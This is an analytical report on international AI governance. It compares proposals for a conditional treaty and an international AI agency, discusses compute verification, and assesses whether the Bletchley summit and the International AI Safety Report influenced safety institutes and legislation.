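The Greek news site Enikos (December 2026), summarising Politico's reporting, lists obstacles including American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a tight timetable. Its headline uses the phrase "coalition of the willing", which suggests one way round them. The G20 works by consensus, so one reluctant member can weaken a text for everyone. Britain could repeat the Bletchley approach, with a general text for everyone and firmer promises from a smaller group. But the smaller group would achieve little on frontier risks without the United States, and would do nothing about Chinese developers without China.

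Governments will discuss AI at the UN in May, at the Geneva summit in June and in the G20 throughout the year. If each host wants its own declaration, ministries with small teams will spend the year comparing drafts. The hosts could instead divide the work, for instance by discussing evidence at the UN, testing in Geneva and incident reporting in the G20.

### Two proposals for going further

Some researchers want binding rules and a body to check them. After reviewing earlier proposals, Scholefield and colleagues recommended a "conditional" treaty that would oblige governments to pause a model's development only if tests found unacceptable risks. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, takes as a model the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites to check that governments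 do not divert material to weapons.

| | Conditional treaty | International AI Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Must include the US and China | Starts with allies and grows |
| What triggers oversight | Training above a set amount of computing power | The same, through national laws that the agency harmonises |
| Who tests models | Safety institutes or other public bodies | Mainly safety institutes, while the agency monitors whether countries follow agreed safeguards |
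| Consequence of failure | Governments must pause development | A country may lose access to advanced chips |
| Role of summits | A place for debate that prepares the treaty | The place where governments develop the safeguards |
| Role of standards | Criteria for audits, possibly from safety institutes because standards bodies are slow | Methods for risk assessments and tests |

#### How the treaty would work

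A developer that wanted to train a very large model would rent computing power from a cloud provider, and the provider would report the amount to the authorities. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management. A safety institute would have access to the model's inner workings and test it at agreed points during development. If the institute were not convinced that the risks were acceptable, the government would have to stop the work, and other countries could look for signs that it had done so. The treaty would ideally also cover military models, which the UN Panel leaves out.

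Supporters of such treaties disagree about where oversight should begin. Proposals in the review set the threshold between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ floating-point operations, so the strictest would cover models trained with one ten-thousandth of the compute required by the most lenient. Scholefield and colleagues leave the number to the safety institutes, which could revise it without a new treaty. This is sensible, but it would let a few technical bodies decide which companies worldwide need supervision.

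#### How the agency would grow

Belfield expects an agency to develop in five stages: safety institutes test the first frontier models, the Network grows, governments develop safeguards at the summits, the agency begins to monitor compliance, and finally it tries out inspections of data centres. A separate agreement, which he compares to the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would let countries import the most advanced chips only if they complied.

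The first two stages have largely happened since he wrote. The third has stalled because the latest summits produced no safeguards for an agency to monitor. The G20 or the Network could take over the job, but the Network's institutes cannot commit their governments, and the G20 has just recommended against new regulators.

### Verification, sovereignty and speed

Computing power is easier to verify than most things governments try to control. Large data centres use so much electricity that satellites and energy records can reveal them. Belfield notes that for many steps in making advanced chips, only one to three companies worldwide can do the work, while the nuclear goods that suppliers control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most feasible source of evidence, followed by remote sensing, inspections and devices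 inside the chips. The devices would need more research, and owners might have to replace or modify their existing chips.

These methods reveal how much computing someone is doing, but the amount needed for a dangerous model falls each year as training becomes more efficient. Belfield accepts that his plan would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made large data centres less important.

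Judging the danger itself is even harder. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that evaluations cannot yet "act as a 'certification' function", yet their treaty would use such evaluations as the basis for stopping a project worth billions. One answer is to require the developer to prove that its model is safe, so that an unclear result leads to a pause. A government would find that rule much harder to accept for its own companies than for a rival's.

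Governments may object that inspections infringe on their sovereignty. Inspectors might see trade secrets or military work, and a country that was ahead would be giving a rival the power to slow it down. The treaty that bans chemical weapons allows any member to demand an inspection of another at short notice, but no government did so in the treaty's first 25 years, partly because demanding one implies a serious accusation. Routine inspections would avoid singling anyone out. Scholefield and colleagues also suggest that an international body could cause less suspicion than inspectors from a rival state.

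The US and China, the two largest AI powers, have different reasons to refuse Belfield's agreement. The current US administration objects even to a UN body that only writes reports. China objects to export controls on chips, and the agreement would build on those controls and make them permanent for any country that did not comply. Access to chips is also a weaker reward for a country that can make good ones itself. Negotiators might do better to offer China relief from existing controls in return for inspections, but the US would then have to give up an advantage before it knew whether the inspections worked.

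Speed may be the hardest problem. Governments approved the IAEA's statute in 1956, but the agency didn't begin policing the spread of nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty until after 1968. Belfield writes that building the institutions he proposes "may take years or decades". Even if negotiators needed only three years, developers would long since have replaced the models that the negotiators had evidence about at the start.

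Governments could reach agreement sooner through a framework convention, in which they first settle general duties and a body to oversee them, then add detailed protocols later, as they did for climate change. The risk is that they never agree on the protocols. Legal scholars cited in the review by Scholefield and colleagues therefore recommend naming the planned protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating each. Other researchers cited in the review consider any such agreement unrealistic in the near term and would strengthen existing bodies instead.

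Both camps could support several measures that need no treaty. A government can already require cloud providers to identify their largest customers, order security audits of developers and make companies report incidents. If several countries collected this information in the same format, a later treaty could build on it. Even without a treaty, an official who received a warning from abroad could use it to check which companies were running large models at the time.

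## Measuring the effect on policy

Summit hosts and report sponsors often take credit for later policies. Sometimes they deserve it, but governments also adopt policies for their own reasons and then announce them at the next suitable event. Anyone deciding whether to fund another summit or report needs to tell these cases apart.

### How to test a claim of influence

"Bletchley led to the AI safety institutes" is too vague to test. It could mean that the institutes would not exist without the summit, that they opened sooner because of it, or that other governments copied Britain's design. An evaluator should choose one meaning and then make four checks:

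1. Put the events in order, starting from the first budget or draft. A body that officials had already funded cannot owe its existence to a later summit. A policy that came afterwards may still have had other causes.
2. Read what officials wrote when they made the decision, such as bills, strategies and impact assessments, which estimate a proposed law's costs and effects. The best evidence is a passage that gives the summit or report as the reason for a particular choice.
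3. Ask the people who decided what they had planned beforehand, and consider what they gain from their answer.
4. Look at similar governments or firms that took no part. If they did the same thing at the same time, something else probably caused it, such as the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

The fourth check is the hardest for AI summits, because Britain invited most of the countries with a large AI industry to the first summit. Sometimes an evaluator can instead compare a policy with an earlier attempt at the same thing.

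### Did Bletchley lead to the AI safety institutes?

Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce that predated the plan for the summit. In spring 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, meant to build up British capabilities and encourage the use of safe AI. Sunak announced the summit in June. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how the government also turned the taskforce towards safety under a new leader, the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth.

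In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, six days before the summit, Sunak (2023) announced "the world's first AI Safety Institute". The government launched it on the summit's last day, putting the taskforce "on a permanent footing", according to its press release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The meeting itself therefore cannot have produced the institute. Preparations for the summit may have done so, but the summit and the institute could also have had the same cause. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had discussed extreme risks with Sunak and suggested that Britain lead a summit.

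The United States announced its institute on the summit's first day. The US Department of Commerce's press release (2023) links the institute to an executive order that President Biden had signed that week, and mentions the summit only to say that the announcement "coincides" with it. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reports that a British official told reporters the Americans had shared their plans months earlier and timed the announcement for the summit. The official wanted to play down talk of rivalry, so this account needs support from documents of the time.

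Accounts of what Britain wanted also differ. *Ethics and Responsible AI Deployment* (2023) reports that some British officials had hoped other countries would strengthen Britain's taskforce, which would test models from around the world. But according to Sifted's *The UK and US are setting up national AI safety institutes*, an official involved in the talks said Britain would try to persuade other governments to set up their own institutes. Officials may have had different aims, or Britain may have changed its plan once it knew what the Americans intended.

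Japan is the best case for influence on policy. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced an institute in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit, and it opened on 14 February 2024. The institute's own account (Japan AISI, 2025) places its founding after both that summit and the Hiroshima process, which Japan had led. Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024* reports that the institute was also meant to work with its British and American counterparts. That suggests Japan wanted a similar body, although METI's official launch notice, *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), cites only growing international interest in AI safety.

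| Institute or similar body | Announced or opened | Other explanation | Likely effect of Bletchley |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Announced 26 October 2023 | Taskforce funded before the summit was planned | Preparations may have strengthened its focus on safety |
| US | Announced 1 November 2023 | Executive order; plans reportedly months old | Timing of the announcement |
| Japan | Announced December 2023 | Hiroshima process | Plausible influence on both the decision and the design |
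| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | AI Act, under discussion since 2021 | Little effect on its existence |
| Singapore | Existing centre given the role in May 2024 | Centre funded in 2022 | Possibly the new role; Singapore agreed during the summit to work with Britain on testing |
| Canada | Opened November 2024 | Funding announced in April 2024 | Unclear |
| South Korea | Introduced at the Seoul summit, opened November 2024 | Korea was hosting that summit | Indirect, through the second summit |

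Dates in official documents also need checking. Japan AISI dates Singapore's designation to May 2025, but *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) already listed it in October 2024.

Attending the Bletchley summit did not guarantee that a government would set up an AI safety institute. Of the 28 countries and the EU that endorsed the declaration, Araujo and colleagues counted only seven that had an institute or something similar a year later. Britain had invited the countries most likely to set one up anyway, so the summit may not have caused these seven to do so.

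Araujo and colleagues judge that the British, American and Japanese institutes were "heavily influenced" by the British process that led to the Bletchley summit. This is an informed opinion that they did not test, because they considered the question of why institutes emerged outside their scope. The three institutes have similar designs, and none has regulatory powers. The evidence supports a modest claim that Britain offered a model to copy and that the summits gave governments a date for announcing their plans. It does not show that the institutes would not exist without Bletchley.

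### Did the International AI Safety Report shape legislation?

The Safety Report could not have influenced the text of the EU's AI Act, which the EU had settled by March 2024, two months before the report's interim edition. The EU's Code of Practice and the California and New York laws came after the first full edition, so the report could have influenced them.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of very large models to write safety protocols. A state senator introduced it in February 2024, the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in September, four months before the first full Safety Report appeared. California's legislators therefore did not need the report to come up with this requirement. Anthropic and OpenAI had also published their own safety frameworks in 2023.

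The Safety Report may still have influenced the version that became law. The opening findings of SB 53 refer to a working group on frontier models that Newsom set up, and that group's 2025 report cites the Safety Report. Rishi Bommasani, one of the working group's lead writers, is also in the Safety Report's writing group. These links make influence plausible, but Bommasani could have brought the same knowledge to California even if the Safety Report had never existed.

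The EU's Code presents the same problem, because Bengio worked on both the Code and the report. If an idea appeared in both, an evaluator could not easily tell whether the Code's drafters took it from the report, from Bengio or from research that everyone involved had read.

#### What a citation does not prove

Officials may cite a report because it changed their minds or to support a decision they had already made. Qiao and colleagues cite the 2026 Safety Report in a footnote to their statement that expert reports regularly update assessments of frontier risks. The footnote shows that they knew of the report, but not that it changed any of their proposals. A report can also influence policy without being cited, since statutes rarely have footnotes and ministers often learn of findings from advisers.

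Changes between drafts are better evidence. Suppose a bill requires a developer to test each model once before release. A Safety Report then finds that models increasingly recognise tests, and the next draft adds monitoring after release, with a memo citing this finding as the reason. Together, the change, its timing and the memo would make a strong case that the report influenced the bill. Distinctive wording can also help show whether a bill borrowed from a report. The Safety Report defines loss of control partly by the lack of a "clear path to regaining control", but SB 53 refers to a model evading the control of its developer or user, so legislators did not simply copy the definition.

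On this evidence, the duty to write a safety framework did not come from the Safety Report. The report may have given legislators better evidence and more confidence, but showing that would require their drafts and testimony. Governments could make this influence easier to check by recording in each impact assessment which findings changed the proposal, along with the earlier draft's wording.

### The case for the summits, and the critics' reply

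The memo by Velasco and colleagues makes the fullest case that the summits moved governments and companies to act. They argue that the summits filled a gap left by broader forums and took place regularly without any formal structure. Heads of government attended, so company leaders paid attention, which strengthened the safety teams inside their firms. The memo's list of early achievements includes the Bletchley Declaration, the company commitments, the Safety Report and the British and American institutes.

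Several people who wrote the memo had helped create the process they were judging. Henry de Zoete was Sunak's adviser on AI at the time of Bletchley, and Bengio chairs the Safety Report. Organisers of earlier summits also took part in a workshop that informed the memo. These people know things that outsiders do not, such as which company changed its position and when. But they have reasons to remember the summits as important, and the memo does not compare what happened with what governments or companies would probably have done anyway. The British institute is weak evidence of the summits' influence because the taskforce it grew out of was set up before the first summit.

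Their example of the Seoul deadline for safety frameworks is stronger. Several companies published frameworks close to the deadline, as we would expect if it mattered. However, the EU was drafting its Code at the same time, so some companies may have been preparing for that instead.

Critics reply that summit texts are too general to protect anyone. Peter Kyle, then the British opposition's technology spokesman, responded to the Bletchley Declaration by calling for binding requirements on companies that develop powerful AI. He thought it "not good enough" for Sunak to warn of national security risks and then refuse to rush into regulation. The wording supports his criticism, since the declaration did not require any company to change a model.

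It is harder to show that summits give governments an excuse not to legislate. Britain was reluctant to regulate before the Bletchley summit and slightly less so afterwards. In a March 2023 white paper, three months before Sunak announced the summit, the government called it "premature" to regulate the models behind chatbots. In February 2024, three months after the summit, it accepted that all countries would eventually want some binding rules for the most capable systems.

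Kyle's party then won the 2024 election after promising binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. A year later, with Kyle as technology secretary, the government had still not introduced it. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers may have feared losing investment, particularly from the United States. Ministers would probably have had that fear even without the summits.

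Neither side has measured protection directly. A testing institute could do so by publishing how many dangerous weaknesses it found before release, how many the developer fixed and how long each fix took. These figures would be better evidence of safety than the number of governments that signed a declaration, although they would not show whether the developer would have found the same weaknesses itself.

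### How often non-binding promises are kept

The best-known scores for summit promises come from the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto. For each promise, it gives a government +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for little or none. It converts the average to a percentage, and the G7's long-run figure is roughly 75%.

A government can score 75% without fully keeping three-quarters of its promises. If it fully kept half of them and partly kept the rest, it would average +0.5, which converts to 75%. If it only partly kept every promise, it would still score 50%. The scores measure whether governments acted in line with their promises, whatever the reason, so a government can do well by promising something it had already planned.

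The simplest way to measure the effect on AI companies is to check whether they published a safety framework, as they promised in Seoul. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that 8 of 20 signatories had not. Only three of the eight were Chinese companies.

This 60% is not directly comparable with the G7 average, because the Toronto figure covers many kinds of promise by governments, while the Seoul figure covers a single promise by companies, to publish a framework. That was also among the easiest of the companies' promises, so their record on the others may be worse.

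Some promises cannot be scored company by company. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) notes that the G7's code of conduct contains 11 commitments, but that companies have not signed it as they have signed some national commitments. A scorer therefore has no complete list of who promised to follow it. Summit hosts who want evidence of compliance should publish the signatories, the deadline and the scoring rules when companies make the promise, before anyone knows who will do well.

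### How prepared 24 countries are

The assessment by Qiao and colleagues for the World Internet Conference measures what countries have in place, whatever caused it. It covers 13 high-income countries, 8 upper-middle-income countries and 3 poorer ones, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Its 22 indicators fall into six dimensions:

- institutions and organisation
- safety research and evaluation of models
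- disclosure, incident reporting and independent verification
- spotting risks early and handling incidents
- accountability, including for suppliers, agents and open models
- cooperation with other countries, training and public participation

The table gives the share of countries with what the researchers call "relatively stable arrangements" on some of the indicators. It shows how far institutions are ahead of evaluation, verification and accountability.

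| Indicator | Share of the 24 countries |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half |
| Independent verification and continued review | More than 40% |
| Responding to incidents and learning from them | About 40% |
| Red-teaming and testing of whole systems | Fewer than 40% |
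| Permissions and responsibility for AI agents | About one-third |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | Fewer than 30% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About one-quarter |
| Controlling deployment | About one-fifth |

High-income countries are better prepared overall. The upper-middle-income and poorer groups are about equally prepared, but the poorest group has only three countries, so one unusual case could change the result.

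#### How the tiers work

The researchers split the 22 indicators into 130 yes-or-no questions. For each indicator, they check a country against the conditions for the top tier, S, then work down through A, B, C and D until it qualifies. Tiers S and A count as relatively stable arrangements. The researchers do not add up the tiers or rank the countries.

On incident reporting, for example, a country reaches tier A if it has an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, and a public record since 2024 of officials receiving or handling a specific AI incident. A country with the channel and the duty but no such record gets a B. It moves up to A if its officials publish a notice about one incident, even if they ignored many others.

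The upper tiers therefore often require evidence of action as well as rules. But the researchers check whether public documents exist, which reveals little about how well an arrangement works. They do not test how quickly an office responds to a warning or whether its staff can assess a dangerous model. A government that handles incidents well but secretly may score lower than one that handles them badly and publishes a notice. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that a "no" means only that they found no evidence in the sources they searched.

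Some conditions are easy to meet. A bill that has only reached the legislature can count as "dedicated rules" on the indicator for laws and policies. If a regulator has also opened an investigation into a specific AI product, the country qualifies for tier A without having passed an AI law. The investigation could concern privacy or consumer protection rather than severe risks.

#### Why the scores cannot show that summits work

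Comparing countries that were active in the summits with those that were not would not isolate the summits' effect on policy. The 130 questions cover whether a country has signed joint international statements, hosted governance conferences or belongs to specialist safety networks, so a country can improve its answers by taking part in a summit, whether or not it changes anything at home. The eight members of the Network in the sample are also all high-income countries, so their better preparation may reflect money and expertise they already had.

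The researchers' records could support a better test, because they include the date of the document behind each judgement. If the writing group published them, others could separate what each country had in place before Bletchley from what it added later. After excluding the questions where countries score points for taking part in summits, they could check whether the countries most involved had made faster progress on incident reporting and deployment control than less involved countries with similar incomes.
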